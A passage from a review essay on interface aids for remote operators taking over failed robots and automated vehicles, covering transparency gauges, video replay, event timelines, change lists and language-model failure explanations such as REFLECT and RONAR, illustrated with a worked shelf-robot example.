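*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested a finer gauge with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while participants did a visual search task on a tablet. One group saw an animated heartbeat with a number, and the other had no gauge. The heartbeat rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog cut visibility from about a kilometre to 90 metres, and the screen flashed red at each increase. The drive ended with a takeover request seven seconds before the car would have hit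 a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right.

| Measure | With gauge | Without gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

Drivers with the gauge made their first input about as quickly as the others, with no statistically significant difference, but they avoided the obstacle significantly earlier and more smoothly. They had also answered more questions correctly when the experimenters froze the simulation midway, in similar traffic.

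However, drivers spent about 12% of their time before the takeover looking at the gauge. They also reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice in their peripheral vision, which would reduce the need to keep checking a gauge.

The experiment favoured the gauge in two ways. The reading matched the visibility in the fog exactly, and it had been at its maximum for 40 seconds when the takeover request came, so drivers had plenty of time to put the tablet aside and look at the road. Failure detectors for learned policies are far less reliable, and no one has shown that they give as much warning.

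### Why one score doesn't say where to look

A driver can respond sensibly to a rising gauge without knowing why it rose, because the right response is nearly always to watch the road. A remote operator may have several camera views, a map, force readings and lines of text to check. A high overall score is a good reason to connect to the shelf robot early, but the operator would still have to work out whether the problem was the grip, the arms or the boxes.

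Kunze and colleagues draw on a distinction between two qualities of well-placed trust. *Resolution* means that trust rises and falls with what the system can do, and *specificity* means that trust differs between the system's parts. Their gauge improved resolution, since drivers' trust ratings followed the visibility only when they had the gauge. A single gauge can do little for specificity because it gives one reading for the whole robot.

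VLA-TUG also predicts the type of failure, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. On familiar real-robot tasks it was far better at this than always naming the most common type, but on unfamiliar ones it was only 8% better. Even a correct prediction of "failed grasp" would be little help at the shelf, and might encourage the operator to open the hands.

Separate readings from the grip sensor and the vision software, such as "grip: 95%, order of boxes: 55%", are more useful to an operator if they are calibrated for stopped robots. With these readings, the operator would turn to the boxes within a second or two. If the two percentages were reversed, the operator would check the robot's hands first.

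## Replays and event lists of what happened before a failure

Confidence readings can direct an operator's attention to the boxes, but the live picture shows only their current position. A *replay*, recorded video or display states from before the takeover, can show how they got there. At the shelf, the operator would see the robot's hands close on the lower box while the upper one still lay flat on top.

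Video replay is appealing because it doesn't require the robot's software to interpret what happened. Most experiments on replay have had discouraging results, but nearly all of them tested people looking for changes on a map, which is a different task from finding out why a robot failed.

### How a replay is made

A robot's software has to record continuously to capture what happened before a failure, replacing the oldest images with new ones. When an event such as reaching a force limit or stopping for a long time sets off an alert, the software saves the current recording. It then plays part of it to the operator, perhaps the last 15 seconds, at a chosen speed. It can also mark events such as "grip closed" on a timeline so that the operator can jump to them.

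If the software records its labels and planned movements along with the video, the replay can show the moment the shelf robot went wrong, when the label "upper box" appeared on the lower box.

The window has to begin before the mistake, which may come well before the alarm. Suppose the shelf robot chose its box eight seconds before the force on its arms passed the limit. A three-second window would show only the pull, which could look much like a box snagging on the shelf. A robot that turned into the wrong aisle two minutes before it stopped would need a far longer window. Starting the window at an event, such as the robot's choice of its current target, may work better than starting it a fixed number of seconds before the alarm.

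A window of $W$ seconds played at $s$ times normal speed takes $W/s$ seconds to watch, so 15 seconds of video takes 5 seconds at triple speed. Watching the same video three times at normal speed would take 45 seconds, longer than the 40 seconds the shelf operator needed to find the fault unaided in the earlier rough estimate.

How much the software can speed up the video depends on how quickly the events happened. An aircraft on a map barely seems to move at normal speed, so faster playback makes its course easier to see. But at 20 times normal speed, a robot's failed two-second pull would last only a tenth of a second. The operator probably needs to see a grasp at normal speed or slower, while the robot's walk to the shelf could be sped up.

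### Rewinding a vehicle's video

*Methods and Systems for Providing Remote Assistance via Pre-Stored Image Data* (Herbach, 2019), a patent application from Waymo, describes a "rewind mode" for people who assist automated vehicles remotely. As the vehicle drives, it sends images, and possibly video and sound, to a remote computer, which might keep the last five minutes or the last 200 metres of driving. Distance works better for a vehicle that has been waiting at the kerb for passengers, since its last five minutes would show little change in the scene.

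If the software's confidence in a detected object drops below a threshold, perhaps because a street sign is partly out of view, the operator gets stored images of the object from before confidence dropped. In one example, this is 15 seconds of video. The operator can request more images, and then either identifies the object or gives the vehicle an instruction.

The images are already on the remote computer when the alert comes, so the operator doesn't have to wait for the vehicle to send them. Sending them in advance might add little network traffic, because in the remote-driving process described in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, the vehicle already sends data about its situation continuously while the operator waits.

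A fall in confidence would be a poor trigger for the shelf robot, because its confidence in the label may have been high. The application also covers other triggers, such as a vehicle stopping for too long. It suggests a limit of 15 seconds for a double-parked vehicle and 30 seconds for one blocking a driveway. At the shelf, a stop would have triggered a replay.

Herbach's proposed screen puts the video beside a drawing of what the vehicle has detected, so the operator can compare them. It may also show a question based on the vehicle's guess, such as "Is this a stop sign?" The guess can be wrong, as in one of Herbach's examples, where the question is whether a red traffic light is green.

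This patent application describes a useful design, but it isn't evidence that operators understand a scene sooner when they can rewind it, because a patent application doesn't have to show that the invention helps anyone.

### Finding changes on a crowded map

The clearest test of replay comes from naval air defence. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) had 35 people monitor a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft moving slowly around a ship. When an aircraft changed significantly, such as by coming within 50 miles, suddenly losing height or turning towards the ship, participants reported it by clicking on the aircraft and then on the property that had changed. Each of the three 15-minute scenarios contained about 36 of these changes.

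Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank without warning while the aircraft kept moving. Three of these interruptions lasted 30 seconds and contained one or two changes each. The other two lasted two minutes and contained five or six. Each participant used one of five displays:

| Display | What it added to the map | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Map alone | Nothing | 23 s per reported change after an interruption |
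| Plain replay | Everything since the start of the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | 32 s, with only half the changes reported |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft during the replay | Fewer misses than plain replay |
| Markers without replay | Red triangles that stayed until the participant reported the change | Few misses but the most errors |
| Change list (CHEX) | A table of changes, each linked to its aircraft on the map | 10 s, with no misses and the fewest errors |

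People with plain replay took nine seconds longer per reported change than people with only the map. Some of that was viewing time, since replaying a two-minute interruption took at least six seconds. The replay also did not mark where to look, so participants still had to notice the one aircraft that turned among fifty moving at once.

The evidence that replay did harm is a little weaker than the evidence that the change list helped. Plain replay was significantly slower than every other display in an analysis that separated easy changes from hard ones, but only the change list stood out in the simpler comparison of average times. However, the times include only changes that people reported correctly, so the 32 seconds for plain replay leaves out the half of the changes during interruptions that people using it never reported.

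The list's success is not very surprising, because the computer flagged exactly the changes that participants had to report, so people with the list mainly had to copy its entries. The researchers had also developed CHEX themselves. The result for markers without replay is more informative. The markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so participants often guessed, and they made more errors than with any other display. An operator who sees only a highlight on the correct box could make the same kind of mistake.

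Participants kept using plain replay throughout, starting it 31 to 34 times per scenario even though each scenario had only five interruptions. St. John and colleagues attributed this to a naive faith in realistic displays. Participants may also have kept using replay because they had no other aid. Frequent use is therefore poor evidence that replay helps.

### Event timelines for drone supervisors

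Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to keep the benefits of replay while reducing the time spent watching it. Nine students supervised four simulated drones and left the room six times, for about two minutes each, to do another task. Some had only the normal screens, which included a log of messages. Others also had a timeline with an icon for each event, such as a new threat. In one version, clicking an icon showed the map as it had been at that moment. In the other, people could also play part of the recording at about ten times normal speed.

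Participants with either version of the timeline detected 90% of the events, compared with 75% for those without one. Recovery time did not differ significantly, but with only nine people in three conditions, the study could have missed all but a very large effect. The paper also describes decisions as significantly more accurate with the timelines when there was only one suitable response, but the reported p-value of .102 is above the paper's already lenient threshold of .1.

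The harder decisions in this study are closer to diagnosing a robot failure, because the best response depended on what had happened earlier. In one case, a threat area appeared on a drone's route while the participant was away. It was moving south, so the drone should have gone around it to the north. The timelines did not significantly improve these decisions (p = .816). People tended to recover faster with the icons alone than with the animation, probably because they could skip the time between events.

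Several participants found the timeline cluttered. They used the threat and target icons to decide what to do, and the drone status icons only to fill in a report afterwards. Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events that affect the operator's goals. For the robot at the shelf, that would probably mean showing "grip closed" but not "battery at 80%".

In *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008), twelve people played a commander protecting a convoy with a team of drones. An event timeline was shown on a tablet, separate from the main displays on the wall. The timeline made no significant difference to recovery time or decision accuracy, and only two people clicked on it. Participants found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the wall.

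The paper reports that participants with military experience took 25 seconds longer to recover when they had the timeline. But it also gives a standard deviation of 6.6 seconds for the recovery times of all six military participants, which is too small if some of them averaged 25 seconds more than the rest. Its abstract and the summary of the full technical report, *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007), both report better decisions with the timeline, but that difference wasn't significant, so neither is good evidence of a benefit.

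Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings published a follow-up experiment in 2014 that seems to have had better results. *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, a short project summary from the University of Waterloo, reports that people with an event timeline recovered faster and more accurately. It gives no figures, so it's hard to tell how large the improvement was or what changed since the earlier study.

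### When a change list gets in the way

Participants in the CHEX experiment only had to find changes. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, tested a similar list on people who had more to do. Their 62 students had to classify aircraft by threat, judge how soon hostile ones would reach the ship, and fire missiles at them. About a third had a table of changes, another third had a chart showing when each aircraft would reach the ship, and the rest had neither. Half the scenarios included a 24-second interruption.

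After an interruption, people without an aid took an average of 2.15 seconds to make their first click, compared with 2.57 seconds for those with the table and 2.95 seconds for those with the chart. These delays are small, and they measure first input, not comprehension. But people with the chart also destroyed hostile aircraft significantly later, whether or not they had been interrupted. People with the table also tended to destroy them later, though not significantly so, and reported a higher mental load.

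Participants spent only about 5% of the 40 seconds after an interruption looking at the table, so reading it can't have been the main source of the harm. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to look at an aid takes effort too. They propose hiding these aids just after an interruption and bringing them back gradually. This advice would suit a takeover poorly, because the operator most needs an account of the failure in the first few seconds.

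The experiment put the table at a disadvantage because no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or within 20 seconds of one, so there was nothing urgent for it to show. The table also listed trivial changes along with important ones. An earlier study by Vachon and colleagues, using the same simulation, found that a similar table improved situation awareness. The results are compatible if a list helps people find changes but distracts them when they have other work and the changes hardly matter. A robot operator called to a failure may have little other work, but one who supervises several robots is in a situation more like that of the students in this experiment.

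### From many changes to one cause

These experiments mostly asked people which of many objects had changed. The shelf operator knows roughly where to look, because the hands are holding only one thing. It is harder to tell why the pull failed, but the order of events helps. If the grip had slipped, the hands would have moved back before the box did. If the box had snagged, the hands and the box would have moved together and then stopped, with nothing tilting above them. In the actual failure, the hands closed on the lower box and the upper one started to tilt as soon as they pulled. An operator could probably see that in one viewing at normal speed if the camera had a clear view.

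A remote operator who has just connected to an unfamiliar robot also has no earlier scene to remember. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, recalling the task, detecting what changed, and working out what the changes mean. They report that people without an aid missed up to 48% of the changes made during interruptions. One reason they give is that people remember too little of the earlier scene to compare it with the present one. A replay shows the new operator the earlier scene, so it may help them more than it helped people who had been watching the map for several minutes.

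These are reasons to expect replay to work better for robot failures than it did in air defence, but they are not experimental results. The harder decisions in the 2006 drone study also depended on the order of events, but replay didn't clearly improve them.

Change lists, meanwhile, may do worse with robot failures. The computer could list the right changes in the CHEX experiment because the researchers had decided in advance which ones counted. Nobody can do that fully for a robot failure, because the decisive event may be one that the software recorded as normal. The shelf robot's list might read:

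| Seconds before the stop | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Chose upper box |
| 4 | Grip closed on upper box |
| 2 | Started to pull |
| 0 | Force limit reached |

The events are in the right order, but the list names the wrong box and omits the tilting of the other one, which the software had no rule for detecting. An operator who read only the list would probably conclude that the upper box had snagged, and would pull harder.

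The list would be more useful as an index to the video. Clicking "Grip closed on upper box" would show the image from that moment, with the hands on the lower box. The operator could then check the software's labels against the video without watching the whole window. This design is close to the non-animated version of the 2006 timeline.

The causes of some failures don't show up on video. If a robot stops because a joint motor has overheated, the replay shows it working normally and then standing still, while a log entry gives the cause. Even when the video shows a clear sequence, the event just before the stop isn't necessarily the cause. If a person walks past a second before the force limit trips, an operator watching the replay could easily blame that person.

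### Tests with people who operate robots

A brief search found no experiment from 2026 or earlier that showed remote operators of vehicles or robots a replay at takeover and measured how well they understood the failure.

Designers recognise that operators need to know why they are taking over, which a replay could show. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways of controlling automated vehicles remotely at road works, adopted a requirement from earlier research by Tener and Lanir that the interface should emphasise the reason for the takeover. A line of text could meet this requirement without a recording.

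The closest experiment, *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), used replay for training. Sixty-six people supervised two simulated ground robots through two missions. They drove a robot themselves when it stopped at a hazard and requested help, and they corrected the robots' mistakes in marking target vehicles. Between the missions, an experimenter reviewed four episodes from the first mission with each participant.

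One group saw an annotated replay that coloured the hazards, showed when each robot was driving itself and displayed the participant's own steering and button presses. Another group saw a plain screen recording. The remaining participants saw no video but heard the experimenter describe what had happened. Situation awareness scores rose by an average of 19% with the annotated replay, 10% with the recording and 20% with the description. Neither these differences nor those in task performance were significant, so there was no evidence that either video worked better than a spoken description.

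According to the abstract, situation awareness improved more with the annotated replay than with the plain recording. This claim is based on participants who scored below average in the first mission. Their scores rose by 72% with the annotated replay and 22% with the plain recording, but even this difference was not statistically significant (p = .08). People who score unusually low once also tend to score higher the next time anyway. Every participant had some kind of review, so the overall improvement between missions could have come from practice rather than the reviews.

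None of this shows whether replay would help during a takeover. The participants watched after the mission had ended, when no robot was waiting, and an experimenter explained what they should have done. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by staging failures. Some operators would get only live video, and others would also get a replay or an event list linked to the recording. The researchers would compare how quickly and how often each group explained the fault correctly.

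### What changes while the operator watches

A replay also takes time during which the live scene may change. Watching 15 seconds of video at triple speed leaves the operator five seconds behind. If the replay carries on until it catches up with the present, it takes longer:

$$\frac{W}{s-1} = \frac{15}{3-1} = 7.5 \text{ seconds}$$

A replay shown at normal speed never catches up with the present. A lag of a few seconds may not matter for a vehicle stopped at a closed gate, but in that time a pedestrian could step in front of it, or the upper box could slide off a shelf robot's load. An operator who has just watched the replay could then act on an understanding of the scene that is already wrong.

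The experimental displays combined past and current events in different ways. In the air-defence study, plain replay used the main map, so people couldn't watch the live aircraft at the same time. The 2008 timeline showed details of a past event on the map for five seconds before they faded to show the current state. The 2006 version used a window on a separate monitor, which kept the live map visible, but the researchers found that it didn't do enough to help people relate past events to the present. They suggested drawing past events as traces on the current map, but noted that the effect was unclear. At the shelf, a faint line over the live video could show where the robot's hands had moved since they closed on the box.

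Until someone tests that idea, the safer layout is probably a small replay beside a larger live picture, with a coloured border and a clock counting down to the stop. The software could pause the replay if the live camera or the force sensors detect movement. It should also block movement commands from the replay window, because an operator who mistakes the recording for the live view might try to catch a box that has already fallen.

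## Language-model explanations of a single failure

Watching a replay takes time, and the operator still has to work out what it shows. A language model could go through the recording and tell the operator in two or three sentences why the robot stopped and what to do about it. In early systems, other software first had to describe the camera images, joint angles and planner records in words. A mistake in that description can make the briefing wrong however good the language model is.

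Two systems show the steps in detail. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain failures after a robot had finished its attempt. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o in RONAR, which narrates a robot's work as it happens. Much stronger models have since replaced both models, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The steps that prepare the data are less out of date, because even a better model can do little with a list of objects that has the boxes the wrong way round.

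### Turning a recording into text

A robot's cameras, joint sensors and planner record at different rates, so the software has to match their readings in time. RONAR picks moments 0.2 seconds apart and takes the reading closest to each moment from every source. Its recordings averaged about 1,018 of these moments, or nearly three and a half minutes.

There are far too many moments to describe one by one, so RONAR picks out the key ones. It measures how much the camera picture has changed and how far the robot's base, camera and arm have moved. It keeps a running total of the movement that is above average for the task, and when the total passes a threshold, it saves a key moment and resets the total. It also saves one whenever the planner moves to a new step.

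Wang and colleagues checked how often these choices included a moment within 1.5 seconds of the actual failure. These were the results at the threshold they used for RONAR:

| What the software monitored | Key moments per recording | Failures with a key moment nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Planner steps only | 12 | 57% |
| Camera picture and robot movement | 22 | 19% |
| All of these | 30 | 62% |

No key moment fell close to 38% of the failures. The model might still explain some of these from later evidence, such as a cup lying on the floor, but it would miss anything that was visible only briefly. Lowering the threshold until the software kept about 251 moments raised the share of failures with a key moment nearby from 62% to only 74%.

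RONAR relied mostly on the planner's steps to choose which moments to save, which is a problem for robots that run on an end-to-end policy. At the shelf, the robot's hands closed a few centimetres too low, a mistake that involved very little movement. RONAR would probably save that moment if "close grip" was a step in the plan. Without a plan, it might save several pictures of the robot walking to the shelf and none of the grip.

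REFLECT saves a moment when a sound starts or ends, when the robot finishes a subgoal, or when the relations between objects change. It combines an object detector with a depth camera to detect eight kinds of relation, such as "inside" and "on top of". The result is a *scene graph*, a list of objects and how they relate to each other. A scene graph like this could record which box was on top at the shelf, but it might not record the upper box starting to tilt, because a tilted box is still "on top of" the one below.

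RONAR also makes a scene graph from the sharpest picture within a second of each key moment, leaving out distant objects. A language model then puts the joint readings into plain words, so an arm at 54.59% of its maximum height is described as "raised to about halfway up". The text ends with the plan, including the current subgoal and the outcome of each earlier one. REFLECT adds sounds by matching each one to a list of likely events, which helps when something falls out of view.

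This stage introduces errors. RONAR's published example puts two chairs "above the robot", presumably because they were higher in the picture. It also puts a stool to the right of a coffee table and the coffee table to the right of the stool. The language model that writes the narration receives these descriptions as fact.

### Asking for the cause and the remedy

For each subgoal, REFLECT gives GPT-4 the scene at the end of that step and prompts it to answer yes or no on whether the robot achieved the subgoal. At the first "no", REFLECT supplies the history up to that point and prompts GPT-4 to explain what happened and why. In one example, a robot tries to put a pot on a stove, but the pot isn't in its gripper. The history shows that the robot dropped the pot eight seconds earlier, and GPT-4 gives the drop as the cause.

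If the robot achieved every subgoal but the task still failed, the plan was probably wrong. REFLECT then prompts GPT-4 to compare the plan with the final scene. In one example, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but turned on the second. Once it has an explanation, REFLECT prompts for a plan to correct the failure.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated household failures. People judged whether each explanation was correct and informative, and the simulator showed whether the new plan completed the task. The first figure in each cell is for failures in carrying out a plan, and the second is for faulty plans.

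| Version | Good explanations | Tasks then completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 88% / 84% | 79% / 81% |
| Checking subgoals without the detailed history | 77% / 72% | 51% / 75% |
| GPT-4 summarises all the sensor text itself | 56% / 58% | 65% / 67% |
| No explanation before the new plan | – | 42% / 56% |

The last row is encouraging for briefings because working out the cause first nearly doubled the completion rate for failures in carrying out a plan. A language model used the explanation in this test, but explanations seem to help people too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research, including work by Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), as showing that good failure explanations help non-experts understand what went wrong and assist the robot.

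In simulation, 12% to 16% of REFLECT's explanations were wrong or uninformative, even though the simulator gave REFLECT the exact identity and state of every object present. Accuracy was slightly lower on 30 failures with a real robot arm, which Liu and colleagues attribute to perception errors. In those tests, removing the sound input cut accuracy by around 20% for failures in carrying out a plan.

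The shelf robot lacked perfect perception. If REFLECT took its scene graph from the robot's own vision software, the text would place the upper box inside the gripper. GPT-4 would then mark the subgoal of gripping the upper box as met and search for the cause of the failure in the pull. A separate object detector might get the order of the boxes right, and the contradiction would then appear at the correct step.

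Wang and colleagues tested RONAR on 76 real failures by a one-armed robot doing chores in a home. They report that the full system was 50% better at locating failures and 19% better at explaining them than a version with only camera data. In one case, the robot's arm hit a chair outside the camera's view. Most people who saw the recording thought the robot had failed to find the sink. RONAR's narration included the facts that the arm was extended and the robot was turning quickly, along with a warning that something might be in the way.

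Force readings could add similar information at the shelf, since a load greater than the weight of one box would be good evidence that the upper box was resting on the lower one.

More data didn't help when the model received it raw. When Wang's team gave GPT-4o all the readings directly, its explanations were 11% worse than RONAR's with text alone and 29% worse with images. RONAR also explained failures about 11% better than REFLECT. That comparison was slightly unfair to REFLECT, which had to work without sound because the robot had no microphone.

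### Alert, info and debug modes

RONAR can write its account at three lengths. Alert mode gives only what needs the user's attention. Info mode describes the scene, the robot and its plan in several sentences, without numbers or the names of parts. Debug mode includes everything, down to the speed of individual joints.

*Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025), a thesis by one of RONAR's developers, shows all three for a robot driving towards a table. The alert has 22 words, the info text 85 and the debug text about 200. At four words a second, a fairly ordinary reading speed, they would take about 6, 21 and 50 seconds to read. The debug text would be useless during a takeover at the shelf, because the operator could find the fault unaided in less time, but it might suit an engineer investigating the failure the next day.

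The examples also contain a worrying error. The debug text places two sofas about 13 centimetres from the robot, one in front and one to the left, while the info text describes the same sofas as far away and posing no immediate risk. One of these must be wrong, but someone reading only the info text couldn't tell, because that mode leaves out the numbers. The alert doesn't mention the sofas.

This is a general weakness of plain-language summaries. "Far" and "no risk" are easier to read than a distance, but they are judgments that the language model may have gotten wrong. A takeover briefing should probably keep the number where safety depends on it.

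### RONAR's user study

Wang and colleagues tested whether the narration helped people diagnose failures. They recruited 24 participants and chose four recordings of the robot carrying a cup to a sink, each with one failure. Two were navigation failures, one was a failure in handling the cup and one was a failure to detect an object. Each participant saw all four recordings, each on a different display:

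- video from the robot's camera
- the video with line plots of all the joint and movement readings
- the video with RONAR's key moments and the name of the robot's current step
- the same display with RONAR's alert and info narration added

Each participant got a different one of the 24 possible pairings of four recordings with four displays, so no display could do well just because it was paired with the easiest failures.

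Participants first typed the time of the failure, then explained it in a sentence or two. Three robotics experts independently judged the explanations. The narrated display did best overall, but Wang and colleagues describe it as similar to plain video in accuracy, so its main advantage was that people took much less time.

The last two displays differed only in the narration, so the text itself seems to have helped. The line plots did not make people more accurate than video alone, even though the same kinds of readings had improved the language model's explanations. An operator can't be expected to find a blocked arm in a page of line plots, and a sentence saying that the arm is extended is much easier to use.

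This is closer to a test of comprehension than most of the experiments on transparency displays, because participants had to find a real fault and explain it. It still leaves out much of a takeover, since they reviewed recordings and never controlled the robot. Nothing got worse while they were reading, and a wrong explanation had no consequences. The participants were also mostly young and well educated, and few had used this type of robot.

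The timing procedure also favoured quick explanations. Participants picked the moment of each failure and then saw the true time. The clock for the explanation started only then, so even those who had picked the wrong moment knew the right one when they began explaining. At a takeover, the operator knows when the robot stopped, but the mistake may have come earlier, as it did at the shelf.

### Picking the cause from a fixed list

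A language model writing freely can invent a cause for a failure. Walker's thesis describes another system that limits this risk. Other software chooses the fault from a fixed list, and the language model only rewords the evidence.

The robot was an industrial arm that took requested objects from crowded shelves with a suction gripper. Researchers labelled 192 recorded attempts using a list of faults, such as a poor grip or a collision on the way out. The list includes the shelf robot's mistake, in which vision software selects the wrong object. The researchers trained simple models to predict the labels from the sensor data. For a new recording, the display suggested up to three faults and highlighted the times and sensor readings behind each suggestion.

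Twelve people from robotics labs and student teams reviewed recordings for ten minutes with the suggestions and ten minutes without them. They got through about six recordings either way. They found 74% of the faults with the suggestions and 59% without, a statistically significant difference. Their answers were right about as often, at 77% with the suggestions and 73% without.

This result is notable because Walker found that the suggestions were worse at the task than most participants, who soon realised it. One participant said that even a wrong suggestion often pointed to roughly the right part of the recording. Showing people where to look may therefore help even when the stated cause is unreliable, as long as they know this and have time to check. These participants spent well over a minute on each recording.

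Some participants had trouble with suggestions based on data the display didn't show, because they couldn't verify them. A briefing at the shelf should point to something the operator can see, such as the robot's fingers in the picture at the moment of the grip.

Walker's list had an entry for "something else" to cover faults nobody had anticipated, but the operator would then have to find the cause alone.

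### Newer models and their delays

Developers increasingly give images or video directly to vision-language models. This avoids some of the errors that come from describing a scene with a short list of relations. For example, the model could notice a tilted box. But the few frames that matter are easy to miss in a long recording, so choosing key moments is still useful.

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model decides whether the robot failed and explains why in a single free-form answer, its decisions are less accurate and its outputs inconsistent. It proposes training the model to refine its answer over several rounds. REFLECT's yes-or-no questions were an earlier way of separating the decision from the explanation.

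More rounds may well produce better answers, but they presumably take longer. They also use the same images, so if the upper box hides the robot's fingers, further rounds won't reveal them.

Published accuracy scores also provide little information about the mistakes that matter most to an operator. REFLECT's score combines being correct with being informative, so an invented snag on the shelf counts the same as an explanation too vague to use. The invented snag is much worse for the operator, because it leads them to pull harder. Researchers should count invented causes and omitted facts separately, and record how often an omission was dangerous.

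Delay matters just as much at a takeover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that RONAR's two rounds of language-model summaries make it slow enough to affect people using a real robot. Their user study didn't measure this effect because participants worked with recordings that the system had already processed.

If an unaided search takes roughly 40 seconds and reading and checking a briefing takes 14, as estimated earlier, a briefing that is never wrong must appear within about 26 seconds of the operator starting work to save any time. If operators accept a wrong briefing in one takeover out of ten and lose 90 seconds each time, the average loss is 9 seconds per takeover and the limit drops to about 17 seconds.

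Software can prepare much of the explanation before the operator connects. RONAR writes its narration while the robot works, so it only has to add the latest event when the robot stops. But it gives the model its earlier narration each time, so if that narration mistakes the lower box for the upper one, later narration will probably repeat the mistake. REFLECT starts after the attempt has ended, but a designer could run its subgoal checks as the robot finishes each step.

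### Adapting the explanation to the reader

A stockroom worker and a robotics engineer might need different briefings about the same two boxes. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a University of York system that adjusts explanations to the reader's job and state of mind. COMPASS explains plans for teams of robots and people, such as who does which task on a building site, but does not explain failures.

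COMPASS chooses an explanation's level of detail, tone (formal or casual) and format (paragraph, steps or bullet points), then adds these choices to a language model's prompt. It bases the choices on the reader's role, estimates of the reader's attention and understanding, and how often similar readers have accepted each style. Because attention cannot be observed directly, the software treats it as a hidden variable and allows for errors in the estimate.

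The score for each choice is:

$$U = 5 + 15\,\kappa\, r^{0.88}, \qquad r = \frac{A+1}{A+R+2}$$

Here $A$ and $R$ are the numbers of acceptances and rejections, so $r$ estimates the chance that a reader will accept the style. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 if the style suits the reader's current state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. In a demonstration, paragraphs written for AI experts went from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 and 57. This lowered $r$ from 0.77 to 0.38 and, with $\kappa = 1$, lowered the score from about 17 to about 11. The software then switched to a step-by-step list. Later, when it estimated that the expert was tired, it chose a short set of bullet points.

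Writing less for a tired reader makes sense, but COMPASS relies on separate software to estimate attention, which Vázquez and colleagues did not build. A remote operator's eye movements might provide an estimate, though it would have to be ready within seconds of the operator connecting.

In their survey, 32 people rated an explanation, chose the style they preferred and rated a second explanation written in that style. For the building site, AI experts raised 21 of their ratings and lowered 10, while non-experts raised 16 and lowered 13. The four experts in finance and management mostly lowered theirs. People generally reported that the second explanation helped them understand the plan better, but the survey didn't test their understanding. It also adapted the text to people's stated preferences, so it provides no evidence that adapting to estimated attention works.

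Even control over length was imprecise. Of the 19 people who received an explanation meant to be detailed, 12 thought it was a summary.

For takeovers, the larger problem is that COMPASS aims for explanations that readers accept, and a reader can accept an explanation because it is clear and confident, even if it is false. An operator with little time might well accept "the box has snagged" more often than "the cause is uncertain", and the software would then learn to write more explanations like the first.

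It would be safer to settle the facts and warnings first and let the software change only the wording. The engineer could get the confidence score for the box's label, and the worker could get a picture with an arrow. However tired they are, both should be told not to open the robot's hands. *How can LLMs learn to 'read the room'?* (Vazquez, 2026) makes the related point that a simple summary might hide critical risks from an expert.

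### Two briefings for the shelf robot

A useful briefing for the shelf robot might read:

> The robot's hands are probably on the lower box, but it recorded the upper one. The upper box is tilted on top. Don't open the hands or pull. Check the picture at "grip closed".

This takes about eight seconds to read. It covers the present state, the cause and what is unsafe to do, and it directs the operator to the image that would show if it is wrong. "Probably" is there because the software inferred which box the hands are on. To write this, the language model would need evidence from outside the robot's own record, such as a second object detector or the image from just before the grip.

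With only the robot's record, the same model might write:

> The robot gripped the upper box and began to pull it out. The box caught on the edge of the shelf, and the arms stopped at their force limit. Increase the pulling force to free it.

This explanation is easier to read and sounds more certain. The part about the arms stopping at their force limit is true. But the first sentence repeats the vision software's mistake, the snag is made up to fill the gap in the record, and the tilted box is left out. An operator who follows the advice will probably pull both boxes off the shelf.

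Comparing the briefing with the robot's log would catch the invented snag but not the wrong box, because the log contains the same error. Vazquez suggests that a second language model could check explanations before they reach an operator, but notes that many evaluation methods need a correct text to compare against. Nobody has written such a text for a failure that has just happened.

When the software has no independent evidence, it should write a more modest briefing:

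> The robot stopped at its force limit while pulling, and the cause is unknown. Its record lists the upper box as the one it is holding. The operator should check which box the hands are on before moving.

That doesn't diagnose anything, but it takes about seven seconds to read and sends the operator to the right part of the picture.

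## Language-model summaries of longer robot missions

An operator who returns to a robot after 40 minutes of unsupervised work may not know whether anything went wrong, whereas the shelf robot's operator knows roughly when the problem occurred. The robot could have knocked down a door or driven past an object it should have reported without setting off an alarm. *Robot Mission Summary with Video Foundation Models* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, says operators currently have to catch up by reviewing the raw data themselves, which can mean hours of video.

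An operator who learns that the robot mixed up two boxes at the shelf may also want to check whether it made the same mistake earlier in the shift without anything tipping over.

Software can prepare one general summary in advance, or search the recording for an answer when the operator asks a question. Katuwandeniya, Tian and Kulić (2024), in *What did the Robot do in my Absence?*, built both kinds of software and tested them with people.

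### Choosing frames with and without a question

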